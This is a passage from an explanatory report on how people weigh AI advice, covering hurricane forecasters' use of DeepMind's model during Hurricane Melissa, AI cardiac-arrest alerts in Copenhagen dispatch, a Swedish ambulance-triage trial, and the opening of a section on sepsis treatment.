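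The team could instead ask two people at the start and take the majority view. This would produce the same decisions as the tree, and sooner, but every case would occupy two experts. If only one qualified person is available, they can still write down an answer before looking at the AI's. This keeps their judgment independent, but the 34% figure suggests that they will usually stick to their answer even when the AI is right.

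## How hurricane forecasters came to rely on an AI model

Hurricane forecasters find out within days whether they were right to overrule an AI, while a breast-screening panel may wait years. At the US National Hurricane Center in Miami, specialists issue a new forecast every six hours for each active storm, predicting its position and maximum winds up to five days ahead. In 2025 they began consulting an AI model built by Google DeepMind, and by October they were using it to help forecast one of the strongest Atlantic hurricanes on record.

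The Center's forecasters already used many computer models. The best known solve equations that describe the atmosphere, which takes hours on a supercomputer. DeepMind's model instead learned patterns from decades of global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms, and it can produce a 15-day forecast in less than a minute, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). In 2025 it made 50 predictions at a time. Forecasters used their average, called the ensemble mean, as the model's best estimate, and the spread among them as a sign of how uncertain the forecast was.

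Forecasters had to judge the model by its results because nobody could tell them exactly how it reached its answers. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, calls AI models "something like a black box" in Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025). The model works from data on a 28-kilometre grid, which scientists had thought too coarse for predicting a storm's strength, and DeepMind says it is still an open research question why the model does so well.

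Forecasters came to rely on the AI model gradually. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett, the Center's science and operations officer, says the Center and its partners tested the AI models before forecasters used them for any operational decision. He describes 2024 and 2025 as years of learning about the new tools and building trust in them. Live use began in late June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In August, DeepMind's model gave the best forecasts of Hurricane Erin's track and intensity for the first three days, according to Franklin's figures in Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025). By late October, forecasters had been comparing the model's predictions with real storms for about four months.

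### How the Center scores forecasts

The error of a track forecast is the distance between the predicted and actual positions of the storm's centre, in nautical miles (1.85 km each). The error of an intensity forecast is the difference between the predicted and actual maximum winds, in knots (1.15 mph each). Some storms are much harder to predict than others, so the Center also calculates skill:

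skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

The baseline is a simple statistical model that uses the recent behaviour of the storm and the behaviour of past storms, but no data on the current state of the atmosphere. A perfect forecast has a skill of 100%, one that matches the baseline has 0%, and one that does worse has a negative score.

The Center's two-day intensity forecasts for the Atlantic were slightly more skillful in 2025 than over the previous five years, even though their errors were larger. Their average error rose from 10.0 knots to 13.7, according to Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*. The baseline's error also rose, from 16.5 knots to 23.1, because many of the storms strengthened unusually fast. Skill, the percentage by which the forecasts' error is smaller than the baseline's, therefore rose from 39.4% to 40.7%.

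To compare two sources fairly, the Center scores them only on occasions when both made a forecast. DeepMind's model was not available for the first two Atlantic storms of 2025. The official forecast's two-day track error was 53.4 miles over the whole season, but 49.2 miles on the occasions when DeepMind's model also made a forecast. The model's error on those occasions was 41.4 miles, so it led by about 8 miles. Using the official forecast's whole-season error would have made that lead look like 12 miles.

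The Center also scores only the model output that forecasters could have had in time. Many physics-based models finish running after the official forecast is due, so forecasters take the previous run and shift it to match the storm's current position, and the Center scores that shifted version.

### The AI and the official forecast in 2025

The table shows average track errors for the Atlantic in 2025, in nautical miles. HCCA is a "corrected consensus", which combines several models according to their past performance and is meant to remove their usual biases.

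| Hours ahead | Official forecast | DeepMind | HCCA | European physics model | American physics model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 22.4 | 26.8 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 37.8 | 46.0 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 65.2 | 78.9 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 102.7 | 128.6 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 118.4 | 126.2 | 221.3 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 174.5 | 362.3 |

Cangialosi and colleagues describe the AI as "slightly" better than the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead. Its errors were 4% smaller at 12 hours and 18% smaller at 72 hours. At 72 hours, its skill was 77%, compared with 72% for the official forecast. At five days, it was a little worse than the official forecast. The official forecast beat every other model in the comparison up to four days ahead.

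In the eastern Pacific, the AI and the forecasters were about level for the first day, but the AI's lead reached 27% at four days. Its advantage appeared at short range in the Atlantic and at long range in the eastern Pacific, so it is probably partly luck. The Center's 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025 covered only 13 storms. Forecasts of the same storm six hours apart tend to share their errors, so the scores are weaker evidence than the number of forecasts suggests.

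Forecasters did better on intensity. In the Atlantic, the official forecast and the AI were about equally accurate, with errors of 14.6 knots at three days. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was more accurate at every range.

The human record was best on rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. This can turn a weak storm into a major hurricane overnight. The Center measures success at predicting it with

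critical success index = hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms)

The index leaves out correct forecasts of no rapid intensification. Rapid intensification occurred in about 10% of Atlantic cases in 2025, so a forecaster who never predicted it would have been right about 90% of the time but scored 0 on the index. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) reports that the official forecasts scored higher than any model available in real time, including DeepMind's. However, the index covered only storms that intensified rapidly at some point, so it seems to exclude false alarms about storms that never did, which would favour forecasters who readily predict rapid intensification.

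The AI may complement forecasters in predicting rapid intensification. Its ensemble was the best of the models tested at estimating the chance of it two or three days ahead but performed poorly at shorter range, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The AI starts from a European analysis of the global atmosphere, whereas forecasters can also study aircraft measurements from inside the storm, which are most useful for the next day or so.

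The forecasters had seen the AI's predictions before issuing their own, so the official scores measure people using the AI along with their other sources. None of these scores therefore compares people with a machine in the way the Microsoft study compared doctors with a diagnostic system.

### Hurricane Melissa, day by day

When Melissa became a tropical storm in the Caribbean on 21 October 2025, some models predicted it would move northeast, while others predicted it would stall or drift west. The National Hurricane Center publishes a note with each forecast explaining the reasoning. In the first for Melissa, *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 1* (2025), forecasters put the official track between DeepMind's ensemble mean and HCCA. They followed HCCA on intensity and expected strengthening to be "slow and steady, not rapid".

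The table shows how the official intensity forecast changed over the next four days. Category 5, the highest, starts at 157 mph.

| Forecast issued | Winds at the time | Highest winds forecast | Closest guidance on intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October, 11 a.m. | 50 mph | 80 mph | HCCA |
| 22 October, 5 p.m. | 50 mph | 130 mph | HCCA |
| 23 October, 5 p.m. | 45 mph | 145 mph | DeepMind |
| 24 October, 5 p.m. | 65 mph | 155 mph | DeepMind |
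| 25 October, 11 a.m. | 70 mph | 155 mph | DeepMind |
| 25 October, 5 p.m. | 90 mph | 160 mph | DeepMind and a physics-based model |

On 22 October, Melissa was lopsided and poorly organised, but several physics-based models predicted that it would strengthen sharply once it straightened up. Philippe Papin, the forecaster on duty, predicted a major hurricane (Category 3 or above) within four days. In the Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 6* (2025), he again placed the track between HCCA and DeepMind's mean, with low confidence.

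The next afternoon, DeepMind's mean track jumped from the northeastern side of the models' range to the southwestern side, while two physics-based models shifted the other way. Papin discounted the sudden change and moved the official track only slightly, but he was prepared to follow the AI on intensity. All 50 of DeepMind's predictions now showed a major hurricane, and Papin forecast in the Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025) that a disorganised storm with 45 mph winds would reach Category 4 within three days.

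By 24 October, most of DeepMind's predictions reached Category 5. In the Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 14* (2025), Papin called this a distinct possibility but forecast a peak of 155 mph, just below the threshold. On the morning of the 25th, about 40 of the 50 predictions reached Category 5. In *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025), Papin was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet" because the track was still uncertain. Papin also gave credence to the AI models' track forecasts in that note because the models had been the most accurate that season.

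Six hours later, Papin forecast Category 5. The share of DeepMind's predictions that reached Category 5 was still about four-fifths, but the other evidence had changed. Satellite images showed hints of an eye and a ring pattern that often precedes rapid intensification, and a physics-based model, HAFS-A, also predicted Category 5 (the Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 18* (2025)).

Melissa struck southwestern Jamaica on 28 October with 185 mph winds, according to the Center's *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025). The Eyewall's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review* gives its peak winds as 190 mph, so even the Category 5 forecast was 30 mph too low.

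Papin's caution probably did Jamaica little harm. The two forecasts on 25 October differed by only 5 mph, and Papin pointed out that a Category 4 landfall would do almost as much damage as a Category 5. The Center had been urging people since the 22nd to rush their preparations. Four days before landfall, its forecast of where Melissa would cross Jamaica was off by only 11 miles, according to Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*. Melissa still killed 45 people in Jamaica and 93 across the Caribbean, according to preliminary figures. No one can know how many more would have died if the warning had been later or weaker.

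### Two accounts of the same forecast

Reinhart reports that the AI's track forecasts for Melissa were about as good as the official ones or slightly better, and much better than those of any other individual model. The official intensity forecasts, made by forecasters who used the AI, were more accurate than those of every model, including the AI, up to four days ahead.

Google DeepMind's *AI breakthrough* (2026) puts more emphasis on the model, reporting that it predicted a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica with 80% confidence five days ahead and nearly 100% three days ahead. The Center says it gave almost three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. Its preview of the season's scores calls DeepMind's model "very useful", but says that improved physics-based models also gave forecasters the confidence to make bolder predictions, and that forecasts from some AI models did not always arrive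 in time.

Papin's notes are hard to reconcile with the figure of nearly 100%. In the latest run available to Papin on the afternoon of 25 October, about three days before landfall, four-fifths of the predictions reached Category 5 at some point, so the share at Category 5 at landfall in Jamaica can't have been higher. A run from a few hours later, or a different way of counting, may explain the difference. Nobody can tell from one storm whether the AI's confidence was calibrated.

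Hogsett declines to judge any tool by a single storm and notes that physics-based models did better on some others. A DeepMind representative gave a similar warning in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025). One unusual storm can distort a model's record, whether good or bad. The American physics model wrongly predicted that Melissa would turn away before Jamaica, and that storm alone raised the model's average track error for the Atlantic season by roughly 20% to 30% for forecasts four to seven days ahead, Local 10 reports.

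Hogsett also says that the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model. That had been true over several seasons, but by the Center's own scores it was not true of Atlantic track forecasts in 2025.

### How much weight the AI deserved

An AI that is more accurate than a human forecaster does not necessarily deserve all the weight. The best weight depends on how large each one's errors are and how often they make the same ones. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the AI's three-day track error was 82% of the official forecast's, so suppose that the human forecast is typically off by 100 miles and the AI by 80. If neither has a consistent bias, the weight that gives the most accurate blend is

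best weight for the AI = (s² − r × s × a) ÷ (s² + a² − 2 × r × s × a)

Here s is the typical size of the human error, a that of the AI's, and r the correlation between them. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. When r is 0, this is the same rule as for independent advisers: 10,000 ÷ 16,400, or 0.61. With a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is (10,000 − 4,000) ÷ (16,400 − 8,000), or 0.71. The typical error of the best blend is

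s × a × √((1 − r²) ÷ (s² + a² − 2 × r × s × a))

| Correlation of errors | Best weight for the AI | Error of the best blend | Error of a 50–50 blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 62.5 miles | 64.0 miles |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 75.6 miles | 78.1 miles |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 80.0 miles | 85.4 miles |

If the two forecasts' errors are independent, adding the less accurate human forecast cuts the AI's error from 80 miles to 62.5. At a correlation of 0.5, most of that gain is gone. The human forecast adds nothing to the estimate of the storm's position when the correlation equals the smaller error divided by the larger one, which here is 80 ÷ 100, or 0.8. Someone would still need to turn that estimate into warnings.

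The last column shows the result of giving both sources equal weight. This loses very little accuracy when their errors are independent, but it is worse than following the AI alone when the correlation between their errors is above about 0.58. Someone who doesn't know which source is better can therefore safely average them if they reach their answers in different ways, but not if they usually go wrong together.

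There are reasons to expect DeepMind's errors to correlate substantially with the Center's. The forecasters look at the AI's prediction first, unlike the independent tie-breakers in Berger and colleagues' scheme for diagnosis. The AI also starts from the European Centre's analysis of the atmosphere and learned from data that physics-based models helped to produce. But Hogsett says the AI and the physics-based models make different types of errors because they work differently, which makes combining them worthwhile.

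A consensus model such as HCCA applies the same principle by giving more weight to models that have been more accurate. But past accuracy is not enough to set the weights. If five models share a flaw and a sixth doesn't, a consensus weighted only by each model's own accuracy will count the flaw five times.

### How much weight forecasters gave it

The scores also limit how much the forecasters can have relied on the AI. During Melissa, they often placed the track between HCCA and DeepMind's mean. If they did this all season with the same weights, their average error could not have exceeded the weighted average of the two models' errors. At three days, HCCA's error was 87.4 miles and the AI's was 66.5, so equal weights would have produced an error of at most 77 miles. The official error was 81.4 miles, so under this assumption the AI's weight was at most about 0.29.

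If the two sources' errors were independent, the best weight for the AI would have been about 0.63, and higher if the errors were positively correlated. The forecasters also used other models and changed their forecasts gradually, so 0.29 is only a rough ceiling on the weight they gave the AI. Still, the gap suggests that they relied on it too little over the season, much as participants in laboratory experiments underuse good advice. This is easier to see in hindsight, since a low weight was sensible in July, when the model had almost no record in live use.

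Some of the forecasters' caution was deliberate. They avoid following every jump in the models because officials cannot keep ordering and cancelling evacuations, and they accept slightly larger errors in return. Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, shows the trade-off. DeepMind's track forecasts were the most accurate overall but jumped erratically, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The official forecast moved steadily east, and Franklin thought it had settled on the right track sooner. Average error doesn't measure how steadily or how soon a forecast settles, which matters a good deal to a mayor who has to make a single decision about evacuation.

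### The 2026 season

The AI's lead in forecasting storm tracks grew in 2026. Up to 6 September, its five-day track forecasts across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were as much as 30% more accurate than the official ones, Local 10 reports. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and HCCA's were the most accurate.

Most of this evidence comes from the Pacific, which had a record season. The Atlantic had ten named storms and only one hurricane, Isaias, which hit Florida on 9 October, according to WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026). A week before Isaias formed, DeepMind's model showed that the storm could develop, The Straits Times reports, and Dan Brown, the Center's head of operations, said that AI models predicted its track quite well. The Center published its full 2025 scores in March 2026, so the final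 figures for 2026 may be some months away.

In August 2026, DeepMind and its partners published a test of the model in *Nature*, using storms from 2023 and 2024. On average, its three-day forecasts were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The 2025 Atlantic scores support this for the European model, which missed by 65.2 miles at two days, while the AI missed by 66.5 at three. The forecasters' error reached 66.5 miles at about 63 hours, so the AI had a smaller advantage over them, of roughly nine hours.

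The Center also added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids in 2026, which creates a new risk of counting the AI twice. If a consensus gives the AI a weight of 0.4 and a forecaster averages that consensus with the AI's own prediction, the AI's total weight is 0.7. That may be about right, but the forecaster should know that the weight is 0.7 rather than 0.5.

### Why trust could grow

Forecasters could learn how far to trust the AI because they could check it so often. A two-day forecast issued on Monday can be scored by Wednesday, and a new one comes out six hours after the first. Regular feedback also seemed to restore trust in an algorithm in Leffrang and colleagues' flood experiment.

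Public scoring also helped, partly because the people doing the scoring had an interest in the result. Cangialosi, Martinez and Franklin co-wrote DeepMind's *Nature* paper. But the Center scores the AI, the physics-based models and its own staff with the same published formula, which makes favouritism harder to hide. The Center's own report showed that the AI beat its forecasters.

The forecasters also had decades of practice at blending models, so they could give a new one a little weight in July and more in October instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. Because the Center scores track and intensity separately, they could trust a model for one and not the other. According to Local 10, the European Centre's AI model was excellent on track in 2025 but had essentially no skill on intensity.

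Under this arrangement, specialists weigh the AI's advice before the Center's forecast reaches the officials who order evacuations. But DeepMind also publishes its predictions online, and an official who averages them with the Center's forecast counts them twice.

### When the model is replaced

A track record applies to a particular version of a model, and DeepMind has changed its model several times. In September 2025 Google updated the software that tracks storms in the model's output, which seemed to improve its forecasts before Melissa, Local 10 reports. In October DeepMind put a newer model, WeatherNext 2, into operation. Part of the record Papin cited that season therefore came from an earlier version of the system. In 2026 the number of predictions per storm rose from 50 to 1,000, and by September an experimental WeatherNext 3 was also running.

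A model's old scores can understate its current accuracy as well as overstate it. In August 2026 the European Centre introduced a correction that cut its AI model's intensity errors by a factor of three in tests on 2025 storms. So far the correction applies only to the single-run version, not to the ensemble that forecasters prefer. Someone relying on the 2025 scores would now trust the single-run version too little, but their trust in the ensemble would still be about right.

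Giving the human forecast some weight limits the damage if an update makes the AI less accurate. Suppose an update raises the AI's typical error from 80 miles to 120 without anyone noticing, while the human's stays at 100. If their errors are independent, a decision maker who still gives the AI a weight of 0.61 will typically be off by about 83 miles, which is better than the human forecast alone. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the AI's earlier accuracy would have justified following it completely, and the decision maker will now typically be off by 120 miles. Testing each new version therefore becomes more important as an AI displaces other advice.

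The Center can test a new version on past storms that weren't in its training data, or run it alongside the old version for part of a season. DeepMind has released the code and trained models for WeatherNext Cyclones and WeatherNext 2, so outside researchers can also make these comparisons. But storms like Melissa are rare, and even a season-long trial might not include one.

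## Cardiac-arrest alerts at the Copenhagen emergency call centre

An emergency dispatcher should recognise a cardiac arrest within about a minute from what a caller says over the phone, whereas hurricane forecasters have hours to weigh an AI's advice and soon learn whether it was right. After that first minute, the chance of survival falls by roughly 10% for every minute without resuscitation, according to *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, by Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can talk the caller through chest compressions until the ambulance arrives. Copenhagen's dispatchers, most of them nurses, were missing about a quarter of arrests, and each handled only 10 to 20 a year.

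Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether an AI could help dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest. From September 2018 to December 2019, a model transcribed emergency calls as they happened and updated its estimated probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the probability crossed a threshold, the system randomly either showed an alert on the dispatcher's main screen or kept it hidden. Dispatchers were free to ignore the alerts.

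The model flagged 5,847 calls, and 5,242 of them entered the trial. The researchers then kept only the 654 in which a national registry confirmed a cardiac arrest and the alert could have made a difference. They excluded, for example, calls where someone had already started CPR.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
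| Average time to recognition | 103 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

The difference in recognition could be due to chance (p = 0.15), and dispatchers who saw the alert were no faster. Yet across all the calls it processed, the model flagged 85.0% of arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. When alerts were visible, they appeared on average about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest.

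### Why most alerts were false

The model processed 169,049 calls, of which only 1,110 (0.66%) were cardiac arrests that ambulance crews had not witnessed. Its specificity, the share of other calls that it correctly did not flag, was 97.4%. Because arrests were so rare, the 2.6% of other calls that it wrongly flagged far outnumbered the 85% of arrests that it caught.

| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
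| Arrests detected, out of 1,110 | 944 | 860 |
| False alarms, out of 167,939 other calls | about 4,370 | about 680 |
| Share of alarms that were true | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The last row is the positive predictive value. It depends on how common arrests are (the base rate) as well as on how good the detector is:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × base rate ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

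Sensitivity is the share of arrests detected. If one call in ten were an arrest, 78% of the same model's alerts would be true. At the real base rate, the model could match the dispatchers' positive predictive value of 55.8% only by cutting its false alarms from 2.6% of non-arrest calls to less than 0.5%. These measures are easy to confuse. A 2024 review by Biesheuvel, Dongelmans and Elbers, *Artificial intelligence to advance acute and intensive care medicine*, gives the dispatchers' positive predictive value as 97.4%, which is the model's specificity.

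An alert raised the probability of cardiac arrest from 0.66% to 17.8%, a 27-fold increase, so it was informative even though it was probably false. Some of the false alerts were also understandable. Auditors reviewed them for *When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) and found that callers had described the patient as unconscious in 28% of cases. In another 13%, the patient already had irreversible signs of death.

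Zicari and colleagues report that the designers deliberately favoured catching arrests over avoiding false alarms, though they also worried about the system's credibility. An earlier version reacted to background noise such as passing buses and scraping chairs, which can sound like the gasping breaths of someone in cardiac arrest. The designers made the final version use only words, so it could no longer use real gasps as a clue.

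Dispatchers would have learned about the false alarms quickly. In a one-month pilot before the trial, every alert was visible. At the rate of alerts during the trial, each of the roughly 65 dispatchers would have seen five or six alerts that month, and about a third would not have seen a true one.

### The price of acting on every alert

Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had treated every alert as an arrest, they would have recognised 54 more arrests, 22 where the alert was visible and 32 where it was hidden. They would also have sent 1,519 more emergency ambulances, raising the total by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968. The other 2,764 false alerts would not have added any ambulances, apparently because those patients had received a full emergency response anyway.

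That is about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised. Recognising an arrest is only the first step towards saving a life. Dispatchers started CPR instructions in 69% of the arrests they recognised, and generally fewer than one in ten people survive an arrest outside hospital. An unnecessary ambulance may delay help for someone else. Needless CPR can break ribs, although a person who is not in cardiac arrest will usually react soon.

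The 28-to-1 ratio also shows why an individual dispatcher might ignore an alert. An alert changes nothing if the dispatcher already suspects an arrest, so it needs to be right when the dispatcher disagrees. Among the alerts that would have changed the response, about 54 in 1,573 (3.4%) were true. This figure is rough because the researchers excluded some real arrests from the 54, but it is far below 17.8%. A dispatcher who assumed a disputed alert was false would usually have been right.

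A dispatcher with calibrated trust could doubt an alert and still be right to act on it. Sending an ambulance makes sense if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as an unnecessary trip, and many people would say it is. The trade-off between unnecessary trips and recognised arrests affects the whole ambulance service, so it would be better for the service to set a rule than to leave each dispatcher to decide during a call.

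### Did dispatchers ignore the alerts?

Dispatchers in the trial recognised 296 of the 318 cardiac arrests for which they saw an alert. The other 22, or 7% of the true alerts, count as underreliance. Yet the trial is usually read as showing that dispatchers underrelied on the alerts. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers did not comply with them, and Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) write in *To explain or not to explain?* that dispatchers "rarely adequately acted" on them.

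The trial had little room to show a benefit, because it compared only calls that the model had flagged, and dispatchers missed just 9.5% of the arrests in those calls when the alerts were hidden. The researchers had planned for a 10-point improvement, which was the gap between the model and the dispatchers in their earlier study of recorded calls. Even preventing every miss would have fallen short of that. With this many calls, the alerts would have had to prevent more than half of the misses for the trial to have an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result.

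The share of cardiac arrests missed fell from 9.5% to 6.9%, so the best estimate is that the alerts prevented about a quarter of the misses. The uncertainty around that 2.6-point difference runs from roughly 2 points worse to 7 points better. The alerts may therefore have done nothing or prevented most of the misses.

Treating the result as a success would be just as wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, Puticiu, Pop and colleagues (2025) cite the 93.1% and 90.5% as further validation of live AI support, but don't mention that the difference was not significant.

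The model also gave little help with the arrests that dispatchers missed. Zicari and colleagues report that the humans and the AI missed the same patients, though the AI missed fewer. If that is literally true, the model flagged only about 84 of the 250 arrests that dispatchers missed, so ignored alerts cannot explain the other two-thirds. The audit of the model's own misses suggests why it failed to flag them. In 31% of its misses the caller described a completely different condition, and in 28% the caller said the patient was breathing normally, either of which would also mislead a person. Language barriers played a part in 23%, and a dispatcher who speaks English or German may handle those calls better than a model trained only on Danish.

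Even the 22 rejected alerts may not show distrust. According to Amann and colleagues, the protocol required dispatchers who saw an alert to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing, after which they could dismiss it. Callers can mistake the gasps of cardiac arrest for normal breathing, so a dispatcher who took the alert seriously and asked again could still get a wrong answer, and would then appear in the results as having missed the arrest. Blomberg and colleagues did not report how often dispatchers repeated the questions, which would have been a better measure of whether they took the alerts seriously.

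### Trust, false alarms or the display

No study has investigated why dispatchers did not respond more to the alerts, as Hildt (2025) points out in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* The proposed explanations are therefore guesses, though some fit the evidence better than others.

Dispatchers may not have trusted the system because they had little chance to see that it worked. It was introduced in four one-hour staff meetings and the pilot month, and Blomberg and colleagues later wished they had provided more training. Ambulance crews had no regular way to tell dispatchers what they had found. The calls analysed included only 22 in which a visible alert was right and the dispatcher missed the arrest, so even with perfect feedback, at least 43 of the 65 dispatchers would have had no such case among those calls to learn from.

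The trial made the system harder to get used to. Dispatchers saw an alert in fewer than a third of arrests, because the servers were down for a quarter of all calls, the model missed 15% of arrests, and the trial hid half of the alerts. The same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, so anything they learned from the alerts could have improved their performance when the alerts were hidden, which would make the system look less useful.

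False alarms are a plausible cause. During the trial, the average dispatcher saw about 40 alerts in 16 months, and about 33 of them were false. This could have taught dispatchers to expect an alert to be wrong, though two or three alerts a month are unlikely to have worn them out.

The display may also have mattered. It was conspicuous but did not interrupt the dispatcher's work, and it gave no reason or confidence level for the alert. Dispatchers helped design it, and Zicari and colleagues wonder whether they preferred a design that put little pressure on them. Amann and colleagues suggest that explanations might have helped dispatchers judge individual alerts. But they also cite experimental evidence that explanations may not make people more likely to follow an AI and can make its errors harder to spot.

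### Swedish dispatchers who followed the AI

Dispatchers do not generally reject AI advice. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at two Swedish centres from 2021 to 2024. It covered 1,245 occasions when an ambulance became free and at least two low-priority patients were waiting. A model ranked the patients by risk, and on a random half of these occasions the dispatcher could see which patient it ranked highest.

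When dispatchers could see which patient the model chose, they sent the ambulance to that patient 80.9% of the time, compared with 54.0% when they could not. Seeing the model's choice therefore seems to have changed about 58% of the decisions on which they would otherwise have disagreed with it. They also decided faster, in a median of 96 seconds instead of 202.

The benefit to patients is less certain. The ambulance went to the sickest patient, judged by vital signs measured later, 68.3% of the time with the model's advice and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%, and always following the model 72.2%. The improvement was only just statistically significant, and Spangler and colleagues warn that using a different random seed to fill in missing data could make it non-significant.

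The researchers discarded 350 comparisons, almost all because the dispatcher had run another one with the same patients before sending an ambulance. In 200 of these, the model's choice had been hidden the first time, which is more than chance would explain. Some dispatchers seem to have repeated the comparison to get the model's advice.

Much of the contrast with Copenhagen probably comes from the task. One of the waiting patients had to get the ambulance, so following the model did not require an extra trip, and the advice was not a warning about a rare event. The dispatcher also requested the advice by pressing a button when deciding, whereas a Copenhagen alert arrived unrequested in the middle of a conversation.

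The Swedish trial also tested one of the proposed remedies, showing dispatchers how confident the model was in its choice. A red marker meant higher confidence and an orange marker lower. The model had picked the sickest patient 78.5% of the time when the marker was red and 67.4% when it was orange, but dispatchers followed its choice almost equally often, 81.7% and 80.3% of the time. Adding a confidence level to the Copenhagen alert might therefore have changed little unless dispatchers also learned how to use it.

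### Do false alarms wear trust down?

Biesheuvel and colleagues warn that too many unnecessary alerts from a model can cause "alarm fatigue", and staff may then miss important ones. Neither dispatch trial measured whether a false alarm made dispatchers less likely to act on the next alert. Zicari and colleagues raise alert fatigue only as a possibility to investigate.

The closest evidence comes from Spangler and colleagues, who estimated that the odds of Swedish dispatchers following the model fell by 2% a month, though the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Over the 46 months of the trial, that would mean they went from following it roughly 87% of the time to 73%, a drop too large to dismiss. If the decline was real, mistaken recommendations may have caused it, but so may other things, such as staff turnover or fading novelty. A proper test would record what each dispatcher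 learned about earlier alerts and how they responded to the next one.

### Dispatch systems since the trial

Copenhagen put its system into routine use in autumn 2020, a few months before the disappointing trial results appeared. Amann and colleagues described it as still in use in 2022. There is no good evidence on whether dispatchers now act on its alerts. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) found 18 studies published from 2021 to August 2026. Only the Copenhagen and Swedish trials were randomised. They had some concerns about bias in the Copenhagen trial and rated the risk in the Swedish trial as high. Two of the studies used large language models, and both relied on simulated calls or written scenarios.

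Call handlers might find stroke alerts easier to believe than cardiac-arrest alerts. A model trained on Copenhagen calls detected 63.0% of strokes, and 24.9% of its alerts were correct, according to AAP's *ESOC 2023* (2023). Handlers detected 52.7%, and 17.1% of their alerts were correct. They would have reason to take the model's alerts more seriously than their own suspicions, which was not the case for cardiac arrest. But these results come from past calls, where nobody had to respond to an alert. A Norwegian evaluation by Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026), *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, was also retrospective.

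Call centres are adopting AI without waiting for more trials. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports an American survey of 740 emergency communications staff in which 42% of centres were using, piloting or evaluating it. Respondents wanted it to start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. But Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical emergency calls for more than two years without telling the public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026).

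An AI could also coach the caller directly, so that no dispatcher has to believe an alert. Sensible Medicine's *ChatCPR*, written by one of the system's developers, reports that an AI agent gave better CPR instructions than human dispatchers in every comparison based on recordings of real emergency calls. In all of those calls, a dispatcher had given CPR instructions, so the comparisons did not test whether the AI could recognise an arrest that a dispatcher would miss.

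## Treatment advice for sepsis in intensive care

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to 50 million people a year develop it and about a fifth of them die. Researchers can count dispatchers' mistakes because hospital records eventually show whether an emergency patient was in cardiac arrest, but intensive-care doctors who treat sepsis may never find out which of their decisions were mistakes.

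Sepsis can lower a patient's blood pressure until the organs get too little blood. Doctors raise the pressure with fluids from a drip or with vasopressors, drugs such as noradrenaline that narrow the blood vessels. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. Delay is also dangerous, because mortality rises by about 8% for every hour before treatment starts, according to *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*.

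Guidelines cover the first steps, such as giving antibiotics quickly, but leave much of the later dosing to judgment. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) quotes a clinician who called one specialised intensive-care unit "an evidence-free zone". Whether the patient survives doesn't show if a particular choice was right either, because doctors adjust treatment every few hours and some patients die whatever their doctors do.

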